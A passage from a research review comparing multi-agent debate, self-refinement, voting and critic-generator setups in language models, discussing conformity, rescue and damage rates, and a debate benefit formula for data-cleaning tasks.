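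Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, found the same trade-off across 23 open models. The strongest earlier method they tested, a prompt asking for reflection, helped models keep 7.9 points more of their right answers when all the peers were wrong. It also made them accept a right answer from unanimous peers 15.3 points less often. The one exception was on subjects such as maths and physics, where models could derive the answer. When they had to work through a question before answering, they kept 7.2 points more of their right answers and accepted 9.6 points more corrections, probably because they could check the peers' answer against their own derivation.

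## When debaters give in and when they hold firm

Two experiments from 2026 gave seemingly conflicting results about how models respond to peers, but they measured different things and used very different models. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna report that up to 85.5% of debaters adopted the majority's answer, which suggests that debaters give in too easily. Qian found that debaters ended with their initial choice in more than 90% of cases, which suggests that they hardly respond to each other.

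### Ten copies, in debate and alone

Bertalanič and Fortuna tested three small open models: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-8B. They used GSM-Hard and a set they call MMLU-Hard, with multiple-choice questions from five difficult subjects such as college physics and formal logic. Ten copies of a model first answered each question separately, in at most four lines. The copies then revised their answers twice under one of three conditions:

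- In debate, each copy saw its own previous answer and the answers, stated confidence and shortened reasoning of the other nine.
- Alone, each copy saw only its own previous answer.
- In a control condition, each copy saw reasoning about unrelated problems in place of its peers' reasoning.

All three conditions ended with a vote among the ten copies, so the "alone" condition is ten separate self-refinements plus a vote. Its headline scores are therefore a poor measure of how well one model revises its own work, and the average accuracy of the individual copies is a better one.

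| Model and test | One first answer | Alone, average copy | Alone, vote | Debate, average copy | Debate, vote | Unrelated reasoning, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GSM-Hard | 25.6% | 54.0% | 61.0% | 56.1% | 58.8% | 63.2% |
| Ministral, GSM-Hard | 24.7% | 37.3% | 48.3% | 14.4% | 20.7% | 31.3% |
| Llama, GSM-Hard | 19.7% | 32.2% | 41.0% | 36.9% | 39.3% | 40.3% |
| Qwen, MMLU-Hard | 57.3% | 62.2% | 66.7% | 59.9% | 60.7% | 65.0% |
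| Ministral, MMLU-Hard | 53.7% | 63.5% | 65.3% | 59.0% | 62.0% | 65.3% |
| Llama, MMLU-Hard | 46.0% | 42.4% | 47.7% | 43.8% | 45.0% | 43.7% |

The vote after debate scored below the vote after revising alone in all six rows, although chance could explain both of Llama's gaps. Debate also used two to three times as many tokens. On GSM-Hard, Qwen used 18,240 tokens per question in debate and 5,396 when revising alone, while Ministral used 23,816 in debate and 10,707 alone.

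In three of the rows, though, the average copy was more accurate after debate than after revising alone, and revising alone came out ahead only after the copies voted. On GSM-Hard, voting added 7.0 points to the average Qwen copy's score after revising alone but only 2.7 points after debate, when the copies already agreed more.

Self-refinement helped Qwen on GSM-Hard even without the vote. The average copy more than doubled its accuracy by revising alone. Revision must have produced new right answers, because at least one of the ten first answers was right on only 39.7% of the questions. Some of the gain probably came from having room for more working, because first answers were limited to four lines. A single Qwen copy given more space and told to check its calculations scored 43.5% in one attempt. On MMLU-Hard, the average Llama copy lost 3.6 points by revising alone, but this loss did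 not show in the voted result.

Qwen did best on GSM-Hard in the control condition, where it read worked solutions to unrelated maths problems. It scored significantly lower after debate. The unrelated solutions may have demonstrated useful arithmetic, but reading nine attempts at the actual question helped less. Ministral's score fell from 48.3% to 31.3% with unrelated reasoning and to 20.7% with its peers' reasoning, so much of the drop came from simply having extra text in the prompt.

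Some of these gaps depend on the settings. When Bertalanič and Fortuna raised the temperature, which makes answers more varied, Qwen's six-point deficit in debate on MMLU-Hard became a lead of 1.7 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An earlier run on the same test limited answers to 350 tokens, and by the last round 82.2% of Ministral's debate answers were cut off before stating a result. Debate trailed by 26.3 points in that run, but by only 3.3 points with a limit of 1,024 tokens. The GSM-Hard runs kept the lower limit, but fewer than 1% of answers there were unreadable, so the limit does not explain Ministral's collapse on that test.

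### Agreement with the majority

These are the rescue and damage rates in debate, along with two measures of agreement: the average share of copies that gave their group's most common answer, and what Bertalanič and Fortuna call modal sycophancy, which is where the 85.5% comes from.

| Model and test | Rescue rate | Damage rate | Agreement, alone | Agreement, debate | "Modal sycophancy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
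| Qwen, GSM-Hard | 18.8% | 6.9% | 73.0% | 83.5% | 73.4% |
| Ministral, GSM-Hard | 10.7% | 70.0% | 55.2% | 42.3% | 26.5% |
| Llama, GSM-Hard | 8.0% | 10.9% | 46.5% | 67.6% | 58.4% |
| Qwen, MMLU-Hard | 18.9% | 12.9% | 81.7% | 90.1% | 85.5% |
| Ministral, MMLU-Hard | 17.7% | 14.8% | 84.1% | 83.5% | 80.5% |
| Llama, MMLU-Hard | 15.8% | 21.4% | 64.0% | 79.6% | 70.2% |

The last column counts every copy whose answer matches its peers' most common one, including copies that held that answer from the start, although the paper's main text describes it as copies abandoning their own reasoning for the majority's answer. On MMLU-Hard, 87.2% of Qwen's copies already gave their group's most common answer before any exchange, so the figure of 85.5% after the debate doesn't show that many of them gave in.

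Comparing agreement in debate with agreement when models work alone gives a better idea of the peers' influence. Reading peers' responses raised agreement by 8 to 21 points for Qwen and Llama, but not for Ministral. Even where agreement rose, the peers did not necessarily cause more damage. Qwen's damage rate on GSM-Hard, for example, was 6.9% in debate and 6.2% alone.

Ministral lost 70.0% of its right answers on GSM-Hard, but its copies scattered across different wrong answers, and only about a quarter matched the majority. This looks more like losing track of a calculation when the prompt fills with other debaters' numbers than like deferring to peers.

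Bertalanič and Fortuna also counted questions on which at least one copy was right but the vote was wrong. In debate, this happened to Ministral on 32.3% of GSM-Hard questions. They interpret these cases as the group having known the answer and discarded it. That is doubtful for multiple-choice questions, since ten scattered guesses among four options will usually include the right one. On MMLU-Hard, all three models had more of these cases when revising alone than in debate. Llama's rate was 41.7% alone and 24.3% in debate.

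A more direct comparison shows debate replacing right answers with wrong ones. Over three runs of 100 GSM-Hard questions, Ministral solved 100 cases alone that it failed in debate. In 96 of those cases, at least one copy of the model began the debate with the right answer, and in 56 a majority did.

### Committees that argue but rarely switch

Qian used newer models and 50 questions with no right answer, taken from international opinion surveys. One was whether a university education is more important for a boy than for a girl. Some committees consisted of copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, some combined three different GPT-5.6 models, and some combined Terra with two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. Two or three members took part in each debate.

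Each member first chose an option and wrote a paragraph defending it. On each later turn, it replied to one message from another member, rated its agreement with that message, and restated its own choice. The other members received only the reply. Qian also set a tone for every turn, instructing the member to look for common ground on friendly turns and to attack every position, including its own, on hostile turns. Neutral turns had no such instruction.

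Members reported strong agreement far more often in friendly replies (70.7% to 96.3%, depending on the committee) than in hostile ones (9.5% to 19.3%). A separate model that saw neither the instructions nor the members' own ratings gave the replies the same rating at least 81.8% of the time, so the hostile replies did contain more criticism.

But 92.2% to 96.6% of the members' final choices matched their first. Qian's secret order to oppose a peer hardly changed this. There was no correct option, so keeping an opinion wasn't an error, and we can't tell from these figures whether the members were stubborn or had heard no good reason to change their minds.

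Qian also measured how likely the two open models were to choose each option. Before the debate, Qwen3.8-27B gave the option it later chose a probability of 45.9%. The probability rose to 93.0% once the transcript included the model's stated answer, and stayed near that level even after a peer challenged it. Part of the rise may be an artefact, because Qian measured these probabilities with the model's reasoning switched off, whereas the model had reasoned before choosing its answer.

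Qwen's agreement with its own written argument changed more easily. Qian asked it to rate how much it agreed with its earlier paragraph after reading either a peer's objection or neutral filler of similar length. In 46 of 55 comparisons, the objection lowered Qwen's most likely rating from "completely agree" to "mostly agree". Inkling's rating usually stayed the same.

### Why the two results differ

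Part of the contrast comes from how the experiments count answers. A debater that starts with the majority's answer and keeps it counts toward the 85.5% in one experiment and the 92.2–96.6% in the other. The share of answers that changed is easier to compare. It was 20–70% for the small models in *The Cost of Consensus* and 4.1–5.2% per turn in Qian's two-member debates, so a real difference remains.

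Qian's members also had fewer disagreements. On neutral turns, they strongly agreed with 64.7% to 92.4% of the messages they answered, and a member can't switch to an option it already holds. Hao and colleagues, who saw far more switching, used only questions on which the copies had given different answers.

The lack of right answers doesn't explain the firmness by itself. Bertalanič and Fortuna also tested Qwen3-8B, a small model that reasons at length before answering, on GSM-Hard and MMLU-Hard. It changed 2.2% to 6.1% of its answers per round, much like Qian's members. Debate raised the vote's accuracy on MMLU-Hard from 86.0% to 90.0%, compared with 87.0% after revising alone. In the first exchange, 3.3% of answers went from wrong to right and 0.6% from right to wrong. With 100 questions the gain could be luck, but the model did accept corrections despite its firmness.

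The task affects whether changing answers helps. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tested ten three-member teams made up of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and compared a vote before debate with a vote after two rounds. On commonsense questions, debate lowered the score of all ten teams, by 0.8 to 8.0 points. On school maths, it raised the score of six. A team of one Llama and two Mistral copies lost 12.0 points on general knowledge but gained 3.8 on school maths. Each score has a standard error of around two points, so the smaller differences mean little, but the 12-point loss is too large to dismiss.

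Differences between models are larger still. In *Detection Without Correction*, Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) measured how often models change an existing answer and how often the new answer is wrong. On the harder MATH500 problems, GPT-4.1 changed 9.15% of its answers during debate and Gemini 2.5 Flash changed 1.26%, although their first-round accuracies were within four points of each other. When each model revised alone, the rates were 10.16% and 1.22%. GPT-4.1 therefore revised more often even without seeing an opposing view. Shu's seven judges varied even more, changing between 0.7% and 26.1% of their verdicts on the same programs. Ranking the judges by how often they changed their verdicts gave almost the same order when they saw random verdicts instead of their peers' real ones.

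It isn't clear what makes some models hold firm. Size alone doesn't seem to be enough. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model reached 96.5% agreement in debate on GSM-Hard, more than the 7B version, and scored 58.6%, compared with 63.0% when it revised alone. Reasoning before answering is a more plausible explanation, since Qwen3-8B and all of Qian's members do it. But Gemini 2.5 Flash rarely changed an answer even though Nilayam and colleagues had switched its reasoning off. Differences in training may be responsible, but none of these experiments varied a model's training alone.

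Whether another debater shares a model's answer matters more than how many peers the model sees. When Bertalanič and Fortuna increased the number of peers each Qwen copy saw from two to four and then nine, agreement on MMLU-Hard rose from 81.6% to 90.1%, but accuracy stayed at about 60%. Qian's three-member committees switched answers no more often than pairs did. Wynn and colleagues found that models were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other debater shared it.

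### Hiding who said what

In both experiments, a debater could see its earlier answer and knew that it was its own. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), who had compared debate with voting in *Debate or Vote*, tested the effect of that knowledge in *When Identity Skews Debate*. They ran debates in which each of five copies saw one peer's answer. When the two answers differed, they counted how often the copy took the peer's answer and how often it kept its own. They then removed the labels that marked which answer was whose.

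Their explanation extends the counting model from their earlier work. Suppose a copy's counts are 3 for its own answer and 2 for its peer's, and reading both answers adds a weight to each count. Without labels, the two weights should be equal. If both are 1, the counts become 4 and 3, and the copy keeps its answer with probability 4/7, or about 57%. If the label "peer" raises the weight of the peer's answer to 4, the counts become 4 and 6, and the probability falls to 40%, even though the argument is the same.

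The results mostly fit this account. On medical questions with labels, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model took the peer's answer 80.0% of the time and kept its own 19.2% of the time. Without labels, it took the peer's answer 51.2% of the time and kept its own 48.8% of the time. The labels shifted copies towards the peer in 18 of 20 combinations of model and test. One of the two exceptions was Mistral-7B on school maths, which kept its own answer more than twice as often as it took the peer's.

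A copy whose choices split evenly can still favour whichever answer is right, so an even split doesn't mean that it chose at random. On the medical questions, hiding the labels cut Qwen's damage rate by 64.3% and its rescue rate by only 14.9%. Among copies of one model, a copy with the right answer is paired with a wrong peer about as often as a copy with a wrong answer is paired with a right one, so hiding the labels raises accuracy unless the damage rate started below about a quarter of the rescue rate. By contrast, when Hao and colleagues told instances to resist their peers, corrections fell more than harm did.

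Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma was both attached to its own answer and oversensitive to contradiction. The oversensitivity usually had the stronger effect here, but that varies by model. Members in Qian's study held firm when labels showed which answers were theirs, so such labels don't make every model give in.

### What an objection adds

An opposing view can make a model reconsider without leading it to a better answer. Nilayam and colleagues found that 53% to 94% of changed answers were wrong across 14 combinations of model, test and method. Debate did no better than self-correction. For GPT-4.1 on GPQA-Diamond, 66.9% of changed answers were wrong in debate and 65.9% in self-correction. On the harder MATH500 problems, the figures were 78.7% and 65.3%.

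They concluded that adding debaters or rounds can't improve expected accuracy as long as most changes end in a wrong answer. That doesn't follow, because replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't lower accuracy. On AIME, 84.2% of GPT-4.1's changes ended in a wrong answer, yet its accuracy rose by 8.5 points during the debate.

Their claim that fewer than 2% of changes started from a right answer is also hard to accept. In self-correction on GPQA-Diamond, GPT-4.1 changed 126 of about 580 answers, and its accuracy fell by two points, or roughly 12 answers. Unless unreadable replies caused that loss, at least about 12 of the 126 changes must have replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

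Telling debaters to aim for accuracy doesn't stop them from giving up correct answers. When Wynn and colleagues told models that they would earn a payoff for each correct answer and should maximise it, the rate at which they gave up correct answers stayed about the same and in many cases rose. The instruction gave the models no new way to tell which answer was correct.

An objection can help a model change its answer if it contains something the model had left out. In Qian's debates, members that reported strong agreement after a peer pushed back switched options every time in the all-GPT committees and 55% of the time in the mixed ones, though no group had more than 20 such cases. Members that kept disagreeing switched at most 3.1% of the time. In one exchange, GPT-5.6 Terra had answered that homosexuality was "not a moral issue". Inkling replied that people reading the survey question would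 think it was about real relationships and whether to condemn them, and Terra changed its choice to "morally acceptable". Qian suggests giving debaters different information or tools so that they have more such points to offer, but did not test this.

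## One model made to argue both sides

If self-refinement fails because it lacks a contrary view, a single model should be able to gain as much by writing the objection itself as it would from a debate. Three systems try versions of this idea. One prompts a model to argue against its own answer, one gives copies of a model different ways to solve the problem, and one mixes opposing tendencies inside the model as it writes.

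### A forced counter-argument

Fan, Yoon and Ji (2026), in *iMAD*, use a model's argument against itself to decide which questions need a debate. The system works in four steps:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question step by step and then argues against its answer, which the prompt calls "not optional". It then makes a final choice and states its confidence in each side.
2. A program extracts 41 features from the question, the reasoning and the counter-argument. They include the stated confidence, the number of hedging words such as "maybe", and contrast words such as "however".
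3. A small neural network turns these features into a score between 0 and 1. A high score means that the answer is probably right, or wrong in a way that debate wouldn't fix.
4. If the score is below 0.7, the system runs a debate of up to five rounds between a defender and a challenger, with a judge. Otherwise it keeps the answer.

The challenger disagrees only "when warranted", whereas Liang and colleagues' negative debater had to disagree. Fan and colleagues trained the network on right and wrong answers to two other sets of questions. The features that most influence its score come mainly from the counter-argument.

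These are the results with Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model. The last three datasets ask about pictures.

| Dataset | Single answer | Vote over five | Debate on every question | iMAD | Tokens, debate | Tokens, iMAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 76.6% | 77.3% | 81.9% | 82.0% | 4,034 | 1,300 |
| MMLU | 86.8% | 88.2% | 89.5% | 89.2% | 3,348 | 1,010 |
| GSM8K | 71.3% | 74.5% | 76.4% | 84.8% | 3,446 | 1,025 |
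| OKVQA | 88.3% | 89.2% | 89.8% | 90.3% | 7,803 | 2,601 |
| VQA-v2 | 77.5% | 77.6% | 81.0% | 81.3% | 8,796 | 3,489 |
| ScienceQA | 86.0% | 86.2% | 89.4% | 90.8% | 6,777 | 2,893 |

iMAD used 57% to 70% fewer tokens than debating every question. It also scored much higher on GSM8K, because debating everything did a lot of damage there: it corrected 19.1% of all answers but spoiled 14.0%. iMAD debated only about 22% of the questions, corrected 16.2% of all answers and spoiled 2.7%. The break-even formula explains the difference. About 71% of all answers started out right, but only 14% of the debated ones did, so the debates had little to spoil.

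The network is less impressive on easier datasets. Fan and colleagues count a decision as beneficial if the system debates when debate would fix the answer, or skips debate when it wouldn't. By that measure, 95.9% of decisions on OKVQA were beneficial, but never debating would have scored 95.1%.

The debates account for the whole gain in accuracy. On GSM8K, they corrected 16.2% of answers and made 2.7% wrong, a net gain of 13.5 points, which is exactly iMAD's lead over a single answer. The other datasets add up in the same way, to within rounding, leaving no gain to attribute directly to the counter-argument. Either arguing against itself didn't make the model more accurate, or Fan and colleagues used ordinary answers in this breakdown. They don't separately score the model's final choice after it has argued against itself, so their results can't be used to test the opposing-view explanation.

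They compare first prompts with and without the counter-argument, and including it raised accuracy by 0.9 to 7.2 points. But the scores "with" it are identical to those of the whole system, including the debates, so the counter-argument may have helped only by revealing which answers were doubtful. A control that asked for other extra text, such as a second argument in favour of the answer, would show whether revealing doubtful answers requires an opposing argument.

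The vote over five answers is a weak control for the amount of computation. On MedQA it used about as many tokens as debate, but if it ran at the experiments' default temperature of 0, the answers would have differed little and voting could not have helped much. The single-answer scores on GSM8K also look too low. Gemini scored 71.3%, and GPT-5 nano scored 70.4% in a second test, both below the 76.7% that Huang and colleagues measured for GPT-3.5. Something in the setup, possibly the limit of 512 tokens per reply, may have caused errors that debate then corrected.

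### Different methods instead of different sides

Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Mental Set to Improve Reasoning Through Diverse Multi-Agent Debate*, argue that giving copies of a model opposing roles isn't enough, because they still approach the problem in the same way, a habit psychologists call a mental set. They therefore give each of three copies its own method. One reasons step by step, one first states the general principles that apply, and one writes a Python program, which the system runs. The copies then exchange solutions as in Du and colleagues' protocol, and no copy has to disagree.

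One example problem was a cubic equation whose only real solution is 39. The step-by-step copy answered 81, the copy that started from principles answered 9, and the program returned 39. After the exchange, all three answered 39. When all three copies reasoned step by step, they started with 81, 81 and 37 and never found the solution.

But running a program gives the model outside information, so this example involves more than a change of perspective. These are GPT-4o-mini's results on 700 competition-style maths problems. The last three rows are averages over three runs.

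| Method | Accuracy | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Vote over three step-by-step answers | 68.6% | 1.5 |
| Self-Refine | 67.7% | 2.9 |
| Assigned opposition, judge can stop early | 62.4% | 5.2 |
| Debate, all program-writing | 67.8% | 3.1 |
| Debate, all step-by-step | 69.9% | 4.4 |
| Debate, three methods | 70.4% | 6.3 |

A single step-by-step answer scored 67.3%, so assigned opposition lowered the score by about five points. Mixing methods beat ordinary debate by half a point, which is less than the standard deviation between runs (about 0.9). Both debates produced six responses per problem, while the vote used only three. The three-method debate used enough tokens for about twelve step-by-step answers, but Liu and colleagues did not test a vote that large.

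Open-ended questions about pictures gave better evidence for mixing methods, and no copy ran a program there. The methods were to answer directly, to describe the scene in a structured list first, or to break the question into smaller ones. A judge picked the best response in each round:

| Team | GPT-4o, before exchange | GPT-4o, after | Gemini 1.5 Flash, before exchange | Gemini 1.5 Flash, after |
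|---|---|---|---|---|
| All direct | 74.8 | 77.5 | 66.2 | 70.3 |
| All scene descriptions | 74.7 | 78.3 | 66.7 | 67.8 |
| All smaller questions | 76.0 | 77.8 | 67.1 | 66.7 |
| Three methods | 74.0 | 79.3 | 65.7 | 71.4 |

With both models, the mixed team scored lowest at the start and highest at the end, although every team produced the same number of responses. The copies seem to have learnt from solutions unlike their own. The final leads were only about one point, however, and on multiple-choice science questions Gemini did better when all three copies broke the question into smaller ones (86.7%) than when they used different methods (85.6%).

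Liu and colleagues also looked for mental sets directly. They found 70 maths problems that every copy in the step-by-step debate got wrong in both rounds, but that a debate using another method could solve. The three-method debate solved 48 of them. The debate in which every copy wrote programs solved 49, so switching to one other method worked as well as combining three. The step-by-step debate may have missed some of the 70 through bad luck rather than a mental set, and running it again would show how many.

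### Asking for faults or asking for a verdict

A smaller experiment by Liu and colleagues bears more directly on whether a single model needs to argue against itself. Their standard self-refinement prompt included the instruction to "find problems with your answer", which implies that there are some. They replaced it with a neutral instruction to judge whether the answer was right or wrong and keep it if right. On the 700 maths problems, GPT-4o-mini's gain from self-refinement rose from 0.4 to 2.4 percentage points. The model corrected slightly fewer wrong answers (4.0% of the total instead of 4.7%) but changed far fewer right answers to wrong ones (1.6% instead of 4.3%).

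That brings the single model to about 69.7%, level with ordinary debate and within a point of the three-method debate. It reached that score with less pressure to disagree. Gemini also did better with the neutral prompt on science questions, losing 13.1 points instead of 40.2, although replies in the wrong format counted as wrong and may have inflated both losses. Llama-3-70B did worse with the neutral prompt on maths, losing 10.9 points instead of 5.7. The neutral wording therefore doesn't always help, but the results from GPT-4o-mini and Gemini are hard to reconcile with the idea that self-review fails because it is too agreeable.

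### Opposed versions inside one model

In *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE*, Kim and Torr (2025) try to get the benefits of debate without any written argument. They aim to reduce confirmation bias, by which they mean a model's tendency to go along with a leading question, not its attachment to its own first answer. For example, a model asked which health risks of the flavour enhancer MSG have been scientifically proved may list some, even though the scientific consensus is that MSG is safe.

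Like Tsui's test with planted errors, their method pushes the model's activations along a chosen direction:

1. Kim and Torr take five pairs of prompts with opposite slants, such as requests for evidence that supports or challenges the same claim.
2. They record the activations at a middle layer for each prompt. The average difference within the pairs gives a direction that represents the slant.
3. They add this direction to the activations at seven strengths, from −3 to 3, which produces seven versions of the model. At strength 0 the model is unchanged.
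4. For each new question, a gate measures how closely the prompt lines up with the direction and assigns the versions weights that add up to 1.
5. Every version calculates probabilities for the next token, and the system chooses the token from their weighted average.

With only two versions, one might have a weight of 0.7 and give the word "safe" a probability of 0.2, while the other has a weight of 0.3 and gives it 0.8. The mixture then gives "safe" a probability of 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38. The versions don't read or reply to each other's answers.

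Kim and Torr compared the mixture with a single answer and with a two-round debate among four copies of the model. The results here are for Mistral-7B. TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions, and its leading version uses the wording that Kim and Torr class as negatively biased.

| Method | TruthfulQA, original | TruthfulQA, leading | MMLU, original | BoolQ, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
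| Single answer | 64.2% | 52.1% | 51.2% | 61.9% |
| Debate | 60.6% | 37.4% | 42.5% | 72.9% |
| Mixture | 74.2% | 79.2% | 61.5% | 85.2% |

Debate made answers to the leading questions worse, presumably because all four copies read the same slanted wording and began with the same bias. How much worse is uncertain. Eleven of the twelve debate scores on TruthfulQA, across three models and several wordings, are exact multiples of 1/99, which suggests that the debates covered only 99 of the 817 questions.

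Some of the mixture's lead over a single answer may have nothing to do with bias. It gained ten points on MMLU questions in their original wording, where there should be little bias to remove. The single answers had a limit of 128 tokens and the mixture had 256, and any reply without a clear answer letter counted as wrong. A model that reached its limit before giving a letter could therefore lose points on questions it could have answered.

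The most useful comparison is with other ways of combining the same seven versions. Across models and wordings, a majority vote among them scored 11% to 54%, and a model that judged their answers scored 21% to 69%. Averaging them with equal weights scored 13% to 39%, sometimes below the unaltered model. The gate scored 39% to 85%. So the gain depended on how much weight each version received, not just on having opposed versions available.

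Kim and Torr did not test a vote over several answers from the unaltered model, so their results cannot separate the effect of opposition from the effect of extra computation. They describe the method as needing a fraction of debate's computation. In a 32-layer model with the change at layer 16, the seven versions can share the lower half of the network but must each run the upper half. This takes roughly four times the computation of a single answer, compared with eight responses for the debate.

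### Training one model on debates

In *Debate, Train, Evolve*, Srivastava, Bi and colleagues (2025) moved debate from the answering stage to the training stage. Three debaters discussed questions without an answer key, and reinforcement learning then rewarded a single model mainly for giving the answer they had settled on. On GSM-Plus, a harder version of GSM8K, this raised the accuracy of six small models by an average of 8.9 points. The trained models also beat the three-way debates by 2.4 points, using one answer each. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, scored 55.6% alone, 60.8% in debate and 66.2% after training. Gains on other benchmarks were less reliable, and Qwen2.5-7B fell from 90.7% to 88.3% on GSM8K. A second cycle of debate and training added little and often lowered accuracy.

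Questions on which the debaters agreed at once were also useful training data. When Srivastava and colleagues removed them, keeping only questions that had led to at least one round of criticism, the models scored 4.4 points lower on average than with the full set. The full set was larger, which may explain the difference. The main experiments don't include a model trained on answers chosen by simple majority vote, so they don't show whether the debates taught the model anything that repeated sampling would not.

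### Whether opposition needs a second model

A prompt is enough to make a model produce an objection. In Tsui's experiment, even the single word "Wait" often led a model to correct a planted error. Whether a second instance makes better use of the objection depends on the task. The best evidence that it does comes from safety experiments. *RedDebate* (2025) gave self-critique extra revision steps until it used as many tokens as debate, and debate still reduced unsafe responses more. The paper also compared debate with drawing several independent responses, and attributed the gains to mutual correction. None of the maths or knowledge experiments above includes both controls.

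A second instance of the same model seems useful mainly because it can work out its answer before seeing the first instance's answer. The three-method teams had this advantage, and a single model can get it too by starting again in a fresh prompt with a different method. An instance told to contradict an answer it has already read lacks this advantage, which may be why assigned opposition did so badly on the same maths problems.

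A different model can add knowledge that the first model would not produce under any prompt. Ferreira and colleagues found that teams of different models overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of copies of one model. But a vote over independent answers from the same mixed teams did slightly better than debate.

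## Finding and repairing errors in data tables

A critic checking a data table can often look up the evidence for its objection. For example, it can check the column names to confirm that a cleaning step refers to a column that doesn't exist. Parmar and colleagues at Meta tested whether debate helps with this kind of work. Debate more than doubled one model's score at finding wrong cells, but it tended to worsen the instructions that models wrote for cleaning a table.

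### The generator, the critic and the tests

The generator's output is a structured list, such as the cells it thinks are wrong or the steps needed to clean a table. The critic's prompt gives it an incentive to find errors, and tells it to look for problems the generator missed as well as checking the listed items. Parmar and colleagues used three sets of tasks:

- **Finding errors:** The model lists the wrong cells in 100 tables of US government data that contain planted typos, missing values and other errors. The tables come from *MaTElDa* (Ahmadi, Speckmann and colleagues, 2025), which introduced an error detector that works on many tables at once.
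- **Writing workflows:** The model gets a dirty table and a purpose, and writes a sequence of cleaning steps. These tasks come from *AutoDCWorkflow* (Li, Fang and Torvik, 2024).
- **Answering questions about tables:** Parmar and colleagues drew 200 questions from the 28,136 in *MMTU* (2025). They cover spotting errors, filling in missing values, matching records and matching columns.

The score for finding errors is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged cells that are wrong) with recall (the share of wrong cells that the model flags). The main score for workflows is factual consistency, the share of steps that refer to columns that exist in the table.

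| Model | Finding errors, alone | Finding errors, debate | Workflows, alone | Workflows, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.191 | 0.465 | 0.871 | 0.855 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.078 | 0.388 | 0.796 | 0.667 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.150 | 0.226 | 0.912 | 0.785 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.145 | 0.219 | 0.800 | 0.645 |

### Finding errors

Claude did better with debate on 80 of the 100 tables and worse on 11. A vote over five independent answers scored 0.176, below a single answer. The samples tended to miss the same cells, and the vote discarded correct detections that only one sample had made. The vote used less than half as many tokens as debate, but going from three samples to five hadn't helped, so a larger vote would probably not have matched debate. Debate beat repeated sampling much more clearly here than on maths or general knowledge.

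It is less clear that the critic's opposition caused the gain. Parmar and colleagues attribute it to the critic removing false alarms, and precision did rise from 0.279 to 0.685. But recall also rose, from 0.172 to 0.441, and removing cells from a list can't raise recall. The debate must also have found many errors that the first pass missed. A single model might have found some of them by rechecking the table, but the detection test didn't include one reviewing its own list.

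Gemini's apparent gain from debate came mostly from formatting. When it worked alone, 87 of its 100 answers scored zero because the scoring program couldn't read them. Stricter formatting instructions raised its solo score from 0.078 to 0.374, only 0.014 below the debate score.

Debate also helped Claude on larger tables, though by less. On 15 tables with 10,000 rows, which Claude read in blocks of 500, debate raised F1 by 10 points. Qwen and DeepSeek scored close to zero on these tables with or without a critic.

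### Writing workflows and filling in values

None of the four declines in workflow quality was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Claude's results became more extreme. Its perfect workflows rose from 22 to 28 out of 50, but its complete failures rose from zero to two. In a later comparison on 84 tasks, debate lowered Claude's score from 0.814 to 0.743, a statistically significant drop.

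Factual consistency is a weak measure of whether the data ended up cleaner, because a step can name a real column and still do the wrong thing to it. When Parmar and colleagues ran Claude's workflows and compared the resulting cells with the correct table, the single model scored 0.894 and debate scored 0.899. This comparison is also limited, because their program skipped any step it didn't recognise and most cells in a table may need no cleaning.

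The harm is clearer in the questions about missing values. Claude alone answered 38 of 50 correctly. Debate corrected one of its 12 wrong answers (a rescue rate of 8%) and changed seven of its 38 right answers to wrong ones (a damage rate of 18%).

Debate sometimes helped with tasks that required new values. When Claude had to repair many cells in the error-detection tables, debate raised F1 from 0.206 to 0.467. Parmar and colleagues concluded that a critic helps when it can check each item separately against the table. But when Claude had to produce a single summary of a table, debate lowered accuracy from 92% to 77%.

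The repair scores are oddly high, though. They almost match the scores for finding errors in the same tables, even though a repair needs the right value as well as the right cell. Either Claude nearly always gave the right value once it had found an error, or the scoring gave credit just for finding the cell.

### Critique-induced confusion

Parmar and colleagues call the failure on workflows "critique-induced confusion", meaning that the critic makes unfounded objections and the generator acts on them. In transcripts of 50 tasks, the adversarial critic raised an average of 23.5 points per task, and Claude, as generator, agreed with 95.3% of them. Workflows grew to 13.3 steps, compared with 10.3 when Claude worked alone. Of the operations added during debate, 51.9% addressed problems that weren't in the data.

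Most of the damage came from these additions. The workflows covered about 79% of the columns that needed cleaning with or without debate, but with debate the share of targeted columns that needed it fell from 46.1% to 35.3%. Parmar and colleagues also describe generators withdrawing correct steps, but if that had happened often, coverage would have fallen.

The generator in these transcripts received many opposing views and accepted nearly all of them. This is the same oversensitivity to contradiction that Kumaran and colleagues measured, and here each criticism the generator wrongly accepts adds a faulty step. Qwen accepted only about 60% of criticisms, so the tendency varies between models.

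Debate lowered the score by 6.3 points on tasks where the single model had scored at least 0.95, and raised it by 3.2 points on tasks where the model had scored below 0.60. Parmar and colleagues see this as evidence that critics do more harm when more of the work is already correct. That is plausible, but part of the pattern would appear without any critic, because tasks picked for an unusually high or low first score tend to score closer to the average on a second attempt.

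### The debate benefit condition

Parmar and colleagues turned this trade-off into a formula that they call the debate benefit condition. It uses three probabilities:

- p_g is the share of the generator's items that are right before the critic sees them.
- p_c is the share of items that the critic judges correctly, which the formula assumes is the same for right and wrong items.
- p_r is the chance that the generator finds the right replacement after the critic has correctly rejected an item.

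Suppose the generator always follows the critic's verdict. An item improves if it was wrong, the critic notices and the repair works, which has probability (1 − p_g) · p_c · p_r. An item gets worse if it was right and the critic rejects it, which has probability p_g · (1 − p_c). Debate therefore helps when

(1 − p_g) · p_c · p_r > p_g · (1 − p_c).

In the terms used for other kinds of revision, the rescue rate is p_c · p_r and the damage rate is 1 − p_c. Here are three invented cases with 1,000 items each:

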